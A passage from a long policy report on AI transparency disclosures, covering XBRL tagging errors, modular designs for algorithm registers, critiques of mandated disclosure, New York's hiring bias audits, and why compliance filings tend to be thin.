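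Bills of materials have more institutional support, but there are several competing standards. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) lists three main ones for ordinary software: SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags. SPDX and CycloneDX now have fields for AI. According to *AIBoMGen* (2026), adoption remains limited because good tools are scarce, the files take work to maintain, and the standards are sometimes incompatible.

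### What company accounts show

Companies have been making structured disclosures in their accounts for much longer. In January 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules requiring companies to tag their financial statements in XBRL, a format that attaches a standard label to each figure. Software can then pick out the net income of thousands of companies without anyone reading the reports.

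Companies made tagging mistakes from the start. CFO magazine reported that an automated check of about 3,400 early filings found 18,695 errors among more than 1.6 million tagged facts. That is an error rate of just over 1%, although the program could not detect every kind of error. According to XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble*, a later check, from around 2020, found at least one error in 34% of recent filings. This does not show that tagging got worse, because the 34% counts filings with any error, while the 1% counts incorrect facts. The early filings averaged between five and six errors each.

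Thomson Reuters' *SEC Commissioner Crenshaw Urges Companies to Improve XBRL Tagging* (2021) reports Crenshaw's concern about serious errors in tagging revenue, net income and assets. The law firm Cooley's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks* includes choosing the wrong standard tag and creating a new one unnecessarily.

Companies may create a custom tag when no standard one fits. This accommodates unusual businesses, but software cannot match one company's custom tags with another's. According to staff figures in the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), custom tags made up 17% to 18% of the tags for line items in annual reports from 2017 to 2019, and 19% to 21% in 2020, depending on company size. The rate then mostly held steady or fell through 2024, but companies still needed or wanted many custom tags after 15 years of a detailed standard backed by a regulator.

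Custom tags, which companies create themselves, may not be a failure of disclosure. *Extended XBRL Tags and Financial Analysts' Forecast Error and Dispersion* found that analysts' forecasts were more accurate, and closer to one another, for companies that used more custom tags. The benefit came from custom tags in the footnotes, while those in the main financial statements were slightly associated with worse forecasts. Companies seem to do best when they use standard tags for the main figures and their own for the details that make them unusual.

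The benefits are clearest for software. *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026) reports on a test in which AI extracted figures from 5,000 annual reports. The AI made errors 9.2% of the time with XBRL, 15.8% with web pages and 18.2% with plain text. Most mistakes involved figures that were in the reports, such as one taken from the wrong line or read in thousands instead of millions. XBRL almost eliminated scale errors, because companies must enter amounts in single dollars. But it can't correct a company that enters the wrong amount, and Crenshaw had complained of scaling errors in the tagged data too.

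XBRL tagged figures such as revenue and net income, which accountants had defined long before and auditors checked. AI developers and public bodies have no equivalent definition of an error rate or of adequate human review. Tags would make their answers easier to collect, but the answers could still mean different things, as has happened in the EU's database of platforms' moderation decisions.

### A small core with modules

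The evidence is against using one universal template for AI disclosures, because the things it would have to describe are too different. For example, a dataset has no appeal process, and a rule engine like Avola has no training data. A template that covered everything would give most filers pages of irrelevant fields, and readers would struggle to tell inapplicable fields from skipped ones.

Mamirov and colleagues also argue that another standard would join several that developers already use inconsistently, and might attract few users. A global legal standard, they argue, would take years to negotiate while the technology changed, and governments might agree only on the weakest requirements. The researchers also reject simply advising developers to write better model cards, since advice would not fix inconsistent definitions.

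Das and Guha propose a small shared core with separate modules. The core would contain a system identifier, the responsible organisation, the system's stage and the date of the last update. Modules would cover procurement, data use, human involvement, risk, evaluation and ways to contest a decision. A chatbot that answers questions about parking might need the core and the procurement module. A system that flags benefit claims for investigation would need all six modules.

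The core would let the researcher count each fraud detector once and follow it from year to year, if the register also described what each system does. Das and Guha's example core has no description field, although 14 of their 16 sources include one. Mamirov and colleagues prefer a longer core of 20 to 30 fields for high-impact models, including intended use, the exact names of the main tests, types of training data and known risks. They would require developers to publish it in JSON, a common format for structured data. The two proposals differ in length partly because a government register covers thousands of small tools, while a model card covers one model.

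The design's weak point is that the modules hold the information affected people need most, and if modules are voluntary, many filers will probably complete only the core. Croissant has a similar structure, and its responsible-AI fields are the ones that dataset papers most often leave unanswered. NeurIPS dealt with this by making the responsible-AI extension compulsory. A government could do the same for any system that affects individual rights or benefits, although filers could then avoid the module by denying that their system qualifies, as US agencies can with the high-impact label.

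Registers also need a rule for blank fields. Das and Guha want registers to distinguish structural omissions from reporting omissions. According to Peljto and colleagues' summary, Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana studied 34 EU registers and recommended that public bodies give a reason for each gap. An entry such as "Not applicable, because the system is still in development" takes a few seconds to write, and readers don't have to guess why information is missing.

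Each module would still need precise definitions. An evaluation module for fraud detection could require the number of claims examined, the number flagged, the number of flagged claims that proved fraudulent, and the test period. The researcher could then use these counts to calculate, for every country, the share of flagged claimants who had done nothing wrong. A field that accepted a percentage without the counts would bring back the problem of the three error rates.

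## Who reads disclosures, and do they change decisions?

Better disclosure fields would let a researcher calculate how often a fraud detector flags honest claimants, but most claimants would never learn the result unless someone told them. Few people read official disclosures of any kind. Long before the AI mandates, critics argued that this makes most disclosure laws useless.

### The argument that mandated disclosure fails

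In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the best-known version of the argument, the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) examined laws that require specialists, such as lenders or doctors, to give inexperienced people standard information to help them make a decision. They found several hundred such mandates in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, on subjects ranging from loans and insurance to dog breeding and car towing. They then reviewed existing studies of whether mandates work and concluded that most fail.

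They attribute this to the number of people who must each do something difficult. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, and the company or professional has to supply it clearly. Readers then have to find the document, understand it and work out what it means for their decision. Many don't get that far. In one survey, fewer than 1% of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon. In another study, most participants had some college education, but 40% failed a simple probability question or could not convert a percentage to a proportion.

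The usual response is to write simpler documents. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that this helps much, because the choices are still complicated and explaining them in plain words takes more space. They cite a carefully simplified guide for prostate-cancer patients that still required a seventh-grade reading level, which roughly half the population does not have.

Even if disclosures were readable, there would be too many to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider imagine Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he comes across, from the warning on his toaster to the terms on an airline's website, and spends most of his day doing so. More information might help someone who had only one decision to make, but everyone has many.

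In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed", and argues that mandates can also do harm. A legislature that passes a disclosure rule may feel that it has dealt with a problem and neglect a more effective rule. Well-educated people also benefit most from the documents, while everyone shares the cost.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider offer no single replacement for mandated disclosure. They observe that people facing a hard choice usually want advice more than data, and suggest ratings, expert recommendations, sensible default options and, for the most dangerous products, bans. In a later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urged policymakers to work out which problems need regulation at all, and then what kind would help.

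### Can a disclosure work if few people read it?

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with roughly 85% of this but objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider never define success. Craswell distinguishes static disclosures, which are meant to help buyers choose among existing products, from dynamic ones, which are meant to make sellers improve what they offer. Fuel-economy ratings are one of Craswell's examples. A survey of how many drivers had read the rating would miss any improvements carmakers made because they had to publish it.

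Bubb (2015) raises a different objection in *TMI?*. Bubb thinks the critique is right about documents meant for careful study, such as the 49 that Ben-Shahar and Schneider counted at a typical mortgage closing, but does not cover disclosures designed to prompt a quick, intuitive reaction. Bubb also rejects a general presumption against disclosure and would test each disclosure to see whether it works.

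Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, gives a third reply in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*. Orts lists apparent successes that the critics' book leaves out, including the Energy Star label for efficient products and greenhouse-gas reporting, and argues that a firm that has to report on itself may also start to review itself. Orts's other examples, driving licences and tax returns, are less convincing because they supply information to the government, while Ben-Shahar and Schneider are concerned with information for people making a choice.

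Among the AI mandates, the critique fits New York City's bias audits best, since the city expects job applicants to read a statistical table before deciding whether to apply. It fits the US federal inventory less well, because nobody expects a benefit claimant to read 3,611 entries. The inventory can only work if specialists read it or if filing changes what agencies do.

### What the public wants from a register

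The UK government studied what the public wanted before it opened its algorithm register. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes four weeks of discussion, online and in video groups of six, about algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing. Thirty-two of the 36 participants finished. Almost none had known that public bodies used algorithms, except a few who remembered the one that set school exam grades in 2020.

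By the end, participants wanted public bodies to publish every category of information, but they expected to look at it only if they had a problem themselves. One woman over 65 had little interest in how any particular algorithm worked, but insisted that "the fullest information must be readily available". Participants assumed that journalists and researchers would read the details for them and raise any concerns.

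They also wanted public bodies to tell affected people directly, by letter, sign or local announcement, especially where a mistake was likely or would be serious. This notice would cover what the algorithm does, why the body uses it and how to ask a question. Everything else, including the data, risks and technical details, could go on a website for anyone who wanted it.

BritainThinks chose a small group for variety, so the results cannot show what share of the public would open a record. They may overstate interest, because the participants were paid and had spent a month on the subject.

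The UK adopted part of this design. The Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* describes the register's standard form, which has one tier for a short description of the tool and a second for its data, risks and technical details. But both tiers go into the register, so a driver who receives a parking fine still needs to know that the register exists. Participants had wanted the short version to reach affected people without their having to look for it. BritainThinks had warned that records on a website were unlikely to have much effect on public knowledge and trust, because few people would know to look for them.

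It is still unclear whether the records have had any effect. The Government Digital Service, which runs the register, lists an evaluation in its roadmap for March 2026. The service analysed published records to determine how well they increase public understanding and trust. It reports that this "provided insights" for future policy, but the roadmap does not include the findings. Analysing records could show whether they are clear and complete, but to find out whether they increase trust, the service would have to ask people who had read them and compare their answers with those of people who had not.

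The register grew from 59 records in early 2025 to 125 in 2026. The later figure comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. By the end of 2025, government departments, not counting the public bodies attached to them, had published records for every tool covered by the rules that they had identified by March 2025.

### Oversight bodies, campaigners and engineers

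Specialist readers want more from disclosures than the public does. Nieuwenhuizen interviewed Dutch oversight authorities and watchdog groups, who found their country's registers of limited use. One likely reason is that only 5% of the entries in the study included a fundamental rights assessment, in which an agency considers how a system could harm people's rights and what it will do about it. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, according to Peljto and colleagues' summary of the research.

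In workshops on Avola, a Dutch tool that helps caseworkers decide on welfare benefits, De Troya and colleagues gave two ombudsman staff and two people from campaign groups a map of the system and asked them to mark what was missing or unclear. The campaigners could not tell from the entry how Avola reached its results, when the city had assessed its risks, or whether the assessments applied to the version now in use. They also wondered how the city would handle a complaint in practice.

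The ombudsman staff were less interested in the technology. Their work begins with a person's experience of a decision. One of them pointed out that the contact between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. Another thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The staff also asked which department handled freedom of information requests, because the entry did not name one.

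The entry records that the city carried out a fundamental rights assessment, but not who took part or what they found. City staff let the researchers read the assessment. In it, the city was asked which measures it used to track Avola's errors, and answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". A campaigner who suspected that Avola often made mistakes would therefore have found no error rate in either the register or the assessment.

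Rotterdam's Court of Auditors examined the city's register in 2024 and could not tell whom the city meant to inform.

For engineers, the nearest evidence is that downloads rose on Hugging Face after Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards. But an engineer can download a model without reading its card, and a fuller page may just make a model look better maintained. The experiment also leaves out buyers of finished products. A better test would ask two groups of buyers to choose a model for the same task, give only one group the cards, and compare how well the chosen models performed.

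### What registration changes inside an agency

Nieuwenhuizen also found a benefit that does not depend on outside readers. To register a system, Dutch civil servants had to consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. Nieuwenhuizen called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Van Vliet and others had similar findings in six case studies of Dutch public organisations, according to Peljto and colleagues.

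This resembles Craswell's dynamic purpose and is the effect Orts expects from company reporting. It also means a register with few visitors is not necessarily a failure. But an agency can reconsider a system without improving or abandoning it, and can complete the exercise without learning much. The city had finished its rights assessment of Avola and still had no figure for the tool's errors. De Troya and colleagues think the staff probably lacked the expertise or resources to do better. The benefit is also hard for outsiders to confirm, because a doubtful system that an agency drops before registering it never appears in the register.

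### What a job applicant can learn from a bias audit

New York's bias audits are a good test of what a reader can do with a disclosure. Suppose a woman applying for a job finds the employer's audit, which shows that the hiring tool selected 30% of women and 40% of men. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the women's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

US regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation. Here 80% of the men's rate is 32%, so the women's rate is two percentage points below the threshold. The rule does not settle whether an employer has discriminated, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

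The ratio also doesn't show how many people the tool assessed. If the tool selected three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio would be 0.75, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, chance alone would almost never produce a gap between 30% and 40%.

The applicant also can't be sure whose data the auditor used. The city lets employers that use the same vendor's tool pool their data for an audit, as long as each contributes some. If an audit covers 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and this employer supplied 100 of each, its own results could be very different from the published ones.

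| Data | Women selected | Men selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published audit, all employers | 300 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.75 |
| This employer, if its results were equal | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.0 |
| This employer, if its results were much worse | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |

The published audit is consistent with both of the employer's possible results. Duplicate reports are common enough to make this a practical problem. For *Null Compliance*, the Cornell students found audits from 18 employers but only 13 different reports, because some employers used the same report as their vendor.

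Some applicants would find no figure for their own group. Auditors may leave out a racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios based on few people are unreliable. Auditors omitted 20% of the ratios in the published audits for this reason, and most of the omissions affected Indigenous groups. The law also doesn't require New York audits to test for age bias, though the first US government settlement over bias in automated hiring, in 2023, concerned a system that rejected older applicants.

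The ratio does not show whether the tool predicts how well people will do the job. A program that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 in a large audit and would be useless for finding good employees. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 might measure a skill that the job requires, or it might penalise career breaks that have nothing to do with the job. The applicant would need evidence comparing the tool's scores with employees' later performance, which the law does not require employers to publish.

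Her options are limited too. She can decide not to apply, but few employers publish audits, so she cannot easily find one with a better ratio. An employer with no audit may have a worse tool, or recruiters whose bias nobody has measured. She can ask for a person to review her application, but the employer must agree only if another law requires it, for example because she has a disability. Local Law 144 does not give her a right to sue, but she could complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and cite the ratio as a reason to investigate.

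In practice, a job seeker would probably not get as far as reading an audit. Students who searched for audits often could not find one within 30 minutes, after clicking through an average of 19 pages. The researchers judged that none of the reports contained enough explanation to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

### Who connects a disclosure to a result

An investigator or employment lawyer could do more with a ratio of 0.75 than the applicant can. The AI disclosures that have had visible consequences generally had a specialist reader, who in the cases below compared the disclosure with a second source of information.

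| Disclosure | Who examined it | What they compared it with | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's first inventory, which listed no high-risk systems | CalMatters reporters | The prisons' known use of COMPAS | The second inventory listed eight systems, including COMPAS |
| OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project, a watchdog group | OpenAI's own safety framework | OpenAI defended its interpretation in public |
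| The training-data summary for Apertus | Researchers in Dublin and at Mozilla | The EU template | The developers confirmed the faults and promised to take them into account |

Of the three cases, California's is the clearest example of a correction, although the state credited its own follow-up interviews for the longer list. None of the cases led to a lawsuit or a cancelled system.

A fourth case shows why outsiders also need to keep copies. One New York employer published a bias audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then took it down before the Cornell students began their search. Other researchers had already archived it. *Null Compliance* reports that the employer did not reply to its researchers, so they could not tell whether it was hiding the result or had stopped using the tool in New York.

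The best-known failures of government algorithms came to light by means other than disclosure. *Designing transparency for government AI* cites the UK's exam-grading algorithm, which favoured private-school students, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which came under scrutiny for generating false debts. It argues that earlier disclosure could have reduced some of the harm. That is plausible, but the article gives no example of a published record that has prevented harm.

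### Are intermediaries the right audience?

The evidence mostly supports Nieuwenhuizen's view that public bodies should write register entries for intermediaries. The public seems to want this too, since the British participants expected experts to check the records for them. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data told the Open Government Partnership that civil society organisations can use the UK records to find out where government uses algorithms and explain this to the public.

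Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize mandated disclosure but accept that people become expert at decisions they make regularly, so their critique still allows that intermediaries could use disclosures well. An applicant may only ever read one bias audit, but a researcher who reads a hundred learns what a normal one looks like. Intermediaries can also turn the data into advice, which most people would prefer to the data itself.

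But intermediaries want different information. The campaigners in the Avola workshops wanted dates, software versions and technical detail, while the ombudsman staff wanted to know what happened to the person affected. A register that satisfied the campaigners might still be of little use to an ombudsman.

They also differ in what they can do after finding a problem. A Dutch municipal ombudsman reports to the city council and has a supervisory mandate, so the city has to cooperate with an investigation. Campaign groups have no such authority, but they can publish criticism, lobby officials or go to court, though the entries rarely contain the evidence they need for a court case. The campaigners in the workshops thought freedom of information requests would be too difficult for most citizens and were more likely to come from journalists, academics and groups like their own.

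Intermediaries, like consumers, have limited time. When thousands of entries arrive in formats that software cannot process, they may choose to examine the systems most likely to interest the press or a funder. A dull tool that makes small mistakes in many people's benefits could go unexamined for years.

Agencies that write detailed records for intermediaries still need to notify the people affected. An ombudsman often learns of a problem from a complaint, and a welfare claimant who does not know that software played a part has no reason to mention it. The British participants' short notice would add a few sentences to a letter the agency already sends. The claimant could then take the letter to an ombudsman, who could look up the full record.

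## Why do disclosures written for compliance tend to be thin?

Intermediaries can only use what filers give them, and filers often have something to lose by disclosing more. Yet an influential economic argument holds that good companies will disclose voluntarily and that buyers will then infer that the companies that stay silent are worse. Legislators tend to mandate disclosure where this argument fails, so the reasons it fails help explain what filers do when a law makes them publish.

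### Why silence should give a bad company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers who can prove their products' quality at no cost will do so. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this theory, which economists call unravelling.

Suppose four firms sell AI tools of quality 90, 70, 50 and 30, and buyers pay what they believe a tool is worth. If all four firms are silent, buyers pay each the average, 60. The firms at 90 and 70 can earn more by proving their quality, so they do. Buyers then know that only the two worst tools remain and pay 40 for each, so the firm at 50 discloses as well. Only the firm at 30 is still silent, and buyers can infer that its tool is the worst.

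Models by Jovanovic and Verrecchia from the early 1980s add a cost of disclosing, such as testing, legal advice or the advantage that rivals gain from the information. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) restates these models in a more general form. Suppose four firms are worth 90, 70, 50 and 30, and disclosing costs 25. The best firm discloses because it keeps 65 after the cost, more than the 50 that buyers pay each of the three silent firms, which is the average of their values. The firm worth 70 would keep only 45 by disclosing, so it stays silent, and the two below it have even less to gain.

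With the same numbers, the firms at 90 and 70 could both disclose. If buyers expected this, they would pay a silent firm only 40, so the firm at 70 would rather disclose and get 45. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the outcome with less disclosure is more plausible. The three firms that stay silent in that outcome all do better in it, so they share an interest in persuading buyers to judge silence less harshly.

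A mandate would not obviously help here. Buyers pay 240 in total for the four tools whether one firm discloses or all of them do, and a mandate would make three more firms spend 25 each to disclose. Dranove and Jin report that Jovanovic concluded a mandate leads to more disclosure than is good for society when cost is the only reason for silence. The example leaves out the benefits of better information, such as buyers finding the tool that suits them or firms improving a poor one.

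Unravelling can also fail when disclosure is free, if some firms have nothing to disclose. Suppose four more firms have never tested their tools. Buyers value an untested tool at 60 but cannot tell an untested firm from one that is hiding a bad result. The firms at 90 and 70 still disclose. Buyers pay about 53 for a silent firm's tool, the average of the four untested tools and the two worst tested ones, so the firm at 50 stays silent. Job applicants in New York have the same problem, because an employer that has posted no audit may be hiding a bad result or may not use a hiring tool at all.

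The theory works fairly well for AI capability scores. Most buyers want a more capable model, so good scores help sales. Companies also disclose a lot in their terms of use, which can help them defend against lawsuits, as Wan and colleagues point out. They are less open about risk. Nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 index listed the risks they had considered, but none published enough about its safeguards for an outsider to reproduce the results. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) compares the market for AI with food labelling, where makers of healthier products often disclosed voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often waited until the law required it.

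Sometimes no company in an industry wants to disclose. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarettes, where a company with a slightly less harmful brand gains little by explaining how harmful smoking is. Copyrighted training data may be a similar case, because the first developer to list the books it used would attract claims from authors and might win few customers.

Mandates are therefore most common where filers have reasons to say little. xAI's lawsuit against California's training-data law is a clear sign that the company expected disclosure to hurt it. A mandate requires an answer without removing those reasons, so a reluctant filer will look for the least informative answer that still complies. The filer may also collect less information. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish every finding. An AI developer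 that had to publish every risk test could likewise run fewer of them.

### The price of posting a bad audit

Under New York City's bias-audit law, an employer with a poor result risks a discrimination case that uses the audit as evidence if it posts the audit, and a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day if it doesn't.

The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that the city imposes it. Nobody knows that chance, so the calculation below assumes one in 17, because the city found one problem in a set of posted audits where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. That ratio reflects how well the city reviewed posted audits, so it is only a stand-in for the chance of catching an employer that posted nothing.

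As an example of what posting an audit could cost a company, *Null Compliance* cites a 2023 case in which iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its hiring software rejected older applicants. Nobody knows how much a posted audit raises the chance of such a case, but one can calculate how large the increase must be before posting costs more than not posting.

| Violation by an employer that posts nothing | Expected fine | Increase in the chance of a $365,000 settlement that would cost as much |
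|---|---|---|
| One, at $500 | $29 | 1 in 12,400 |
| One, at $1,500 | $88 | 1 in 4,100 |
| One a day for a year, at $1,500 ($547,500 in total) | $32,200 | 1 in 11 |

When the expected fine is $88, almost any legal risk is a reason to withhold a bad audit. But an employer that posts nothing for a year commits more than one violation, and withholding is much less attractive at the maximum daily fine. The law's text does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, so the total could be even higher.

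Other omissions make withholding look more expensive than it probably is. The city relied on complaints, and when *Null Compliance* came out, its researchers knew of none. The chance of a fine for a missing audit was therefore probably well below one in 17, though the city has since promised better enforcement. The settlement is also an imperfect guide, because software that rejects everyone over a certain age is much easier to challenge than a gap between two groups' success rates. A private lawsuit could cost more or less. Withholding the audit does not make a biased tool lawful, and a rejected applicant can still sue.

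Posting an audit is risky mainly for employers with bad results, although *Null Compliance* points out that a ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee protection from a lawsuit. An employer can avoid the risk by never commissioning an audit, and *Null Compliance* describes the incentive towards such "deliberate ignorance" as strong. No federal body has promised to protect employers from claims that rest on an audit they posted to comply with a local law. Similarly, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at a 2026 workshop on AI risk said AI companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks if they lack legal protection.

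EU fines for a missing training-content summary are far larger. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine of 3% is €300 million, and at the same one-in-17 chance the expected fine is about €17.6 million. The real chance should be higher because a missing summary is easier to spot than a missing audit.

Fines of this size give a company a strong reason to file something but less reason to make it detailed, because a company that has filed is no longer an obvious target and the AI Office has yet to settle how much detail is enough. Consistent with this, the number of summaries rose sharply during 2026, but the largest developers' grades were mediocre.

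### Vague rules and empty boxes

EU law requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training data, and California law requires a "high-level" one. A developer's lawyer will usually prefer a general phrase such as "news and reference websites", which is almost certainly true, to a list of several hundred thousand domain names. The list might contain errors, would show rivals where the company gets its data, and would help website owners who want to sue. If both arguably comply, the company gains only goodwill by publishing the list.

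*Null Compliance* cites research showing that cautious firms may do more than a law requires when they are unsure what it covers. One New York employer posted a bias audit under a long disclaimer explaining why, in its opinion, the law did not apply to its tool. Such overcompliance makes sense when the extra document is harmless, but when the detail itself creates the legal risk, as with a list of copied websites, caution leads to shorter answers.

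A form that accepts free text gives filers the same freedom, even if its questions are clear. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies the FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for companies that sell AI to American state and local governments. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public-sector organisations, wrote the form and publishes many of the answers in a searchable registry. The law doesn't require vendors to file, but they must complete a FactSheet to join the coalition.

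Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 earned the top score. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of these mentioned a type of measurement without giving a number. Others gave a number that readers could not interpret, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing".

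Some vendors answered the question on performance with a benefit to the customer, such as a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time. That is a reasonable answer to an open question, and some buyers wanted it. One city finance specialist told the researchers that how the AI worked mattered less than how it solved the problem. A police chief might find the time saving useful, but a defence lawyer would want to know how often the software puts something false in a report, and the vendor could complete the form without giving that information.

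### Filers who do not have the answer

Some vendors give thin answers because they don't have the information. Many vendors build on a large model from another company, such as OpenAI, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that these vendors often could not describe the model's original training data because they had never seen it. Several vendors suggested adding standard answers for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT".

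Suppose a county buys a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, to answer residents' questions about benefits. The vendor knows which county web pages it gave the chatbot but not what data the model was trained on. OpenAI's public summary of that data lists kinds of website. The county can only pass on what the vendor gives it. The vendor, OpenAI and the county could answer every question truthfully, and a resident would still not learn whether the training data included the state's benefit rules, or how old a version it included.

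Public bodies often know even less than vendors about the algorithms they use. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Brauneis and Goodman, who sent public-records requests to 42 US agencies and found that they consistently lacked basic information about their algorithms, including the data behind them. Even if an agency is willing to disclose, an official filling in a register entry for such a system has little to write.

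New York's law has the same built-in weakness. It requires employers to publish, but most of them lease their hiring tools. *Null Compliance* explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Usually neither the employer nor the auditor it hires can examine the vendor's code or training data.

Lack of information does not fully excuse thin disclosures. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI know which crawlers they run and which version of an archive they downloaded, so they cannot blame ignorance for thin summaries. An agency can also require information from a vendor in the contract, and one that did not do so shares the blame for what its disclosure lacks.

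### Complying for show

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to civil rights laws with vague requirements. Many created anti-discrimination policies and offices, which showed good intentions whether or not they changed who got hired, and judges came to accept these as evidence that an employer was obeying the law. Scholars call this symbolic compliance. *ESR* (2021), a proposal for ethics reviews of AI research, similarly warns that companies' internal compliance structures can become "window dressing".

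A thin disclosure can serve the same purpose as a detailed one if the people who check it care only whether it exists. The GovAI Coalition's reviewers mainly check FactSheets for completeness and leave each government to judge the quality and accuracy of the answers. One vendor was therefore able to fill a box with a promise of "thoughtful design" that ensures safe, responsible and ethical use. Others gave broken links or wrote that their governance processes were still "in progress". New York City's agencies face little more pressure. City & State New York reports that some of the city's risk assessments of AI tools are done on a "consultative or voluntary basis".

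Symbolic compliance is hard to prove from a document alone, because a filer who is hiding something, one who knows nothing and one who is complying only as a formality may all write the same sentence. Evidence from inside the organisation is better. Nieuwenhuizen found that registering a system made Dutch civil servants reconsider it, so at least some of the Dutch register's thin entries came from a process that was not purely symbolic.

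Record-keeping can also change an organisation in ways nobody intended. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on Philip Agre's 1990s account of how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. The paper uses "accountability capture" for the similar changes that follow when an organisation keeps records to account for its algorithms. The term is broader than symbolic compliance, since these changes can be real and beneficial.

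Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them described the change as positive. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded the process. One described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet performance targets and reversed the changes after the audit. An outsider reading those records would have seen a complete but false account.

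The survey is limited as evidence about disclosure because its participants came from an online panel, mostly had five years' experience or less, and described internal records rather than published ones. Their most common reason for keeping the records, given by 74%, was to monitor or improve the system. Staff who later have to write a public entry will probably start from those records, which may include plenty about uptime and customer use but nothing about people the system wrongly rejected.

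### Good reasons to be brief

Filers also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Some vendors feared that anything they wrote for a public agency would be released under freedom of information laws. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that it "could get right into your competitor's hands", and another called its methods "our edge". Small firms without legal staff feared this most.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that a company can often protect its trade secrets by publishing less specific information, or by publishing its tests and their results. If Amazon had a perfect model for identifying the best engineers, it would not want Google to see how the model worked, but it could safely describe its data sources and labels. The paper recommends requiring "error profiles", which show what kinds of mistakes a system makes and how often, for systems used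 in socially important decisions.

This works when the reader needs a result and only the method is secret. A welfare claimant, for example, can use an error rate without seeing any code. It does not work for the newspaper publisher, because the list of crawled sites is the information the publisher needs and may itself be a trade secret. Trade secrecy does not justify every gap, though. A crawler's name is hardly a secret, since a crawler that identifies itself leaves its name in the records of each site it visits.

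Security is a stronger reason for thin disclosures in a few areas. A developer that published its full test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might help someone make one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports support for a tiered system, in which the public would see general findings and only trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and figures. This would give regulators more information, but campaigners and journalists would still have to rely on the general findings.

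Privacy matters mostly for records about individuals. Ten participants in Chappidi and colleagues' study named privacy and consent rules as an obstacle to recording information automatically. A public body should not publish a welfare recipient's file to show how its software works, but it can usually publish totals, so privacy is rarely a reason for leaving out an error rate.

Cost probably also explains some of the gaps in local registers, because a form that takes two weeks to complete is a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a town with a single IT officer. It does not explain the results for the EU's training summaries, where some small developers outscored the richest companies.

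### Which explanation fits which filing

No single explanation covers all these documents. For each type, the table lists the one or two explanations that best fit the evidence and something they do not explain.

| Disclosure | Best explanation | Evidence for it | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audits | Legal exposure | Some employers paid for audits and did not post them | Employers that really have no covered tool |
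| EU training summaries | Legal exposure and a vague standard | Developers with little to fear named their sources on the same form | Why many developers leave out harmless details, such as crawler names |
| California training-data documentation | A vague standard | OpenAI gave far more detail on the EU's form | Whether the EU's larger fines also played a part |
| System cards | Marketing value, legal exposure and, for some tests, security | Companies publish more on capabilities than on risks | Unflattering results that no law required |
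| Government registers | Missing fields, and staff without the information | Many registers have no field for risks or appeals | Empty safeguard fields for US tools already in use |
| Vendor FactSheets | Marketing value, competition and missing information | Vendors explained the product's purpose well and its training data badly | Vendors that gave detailed answers to the same questions |

### Is the form to blame?

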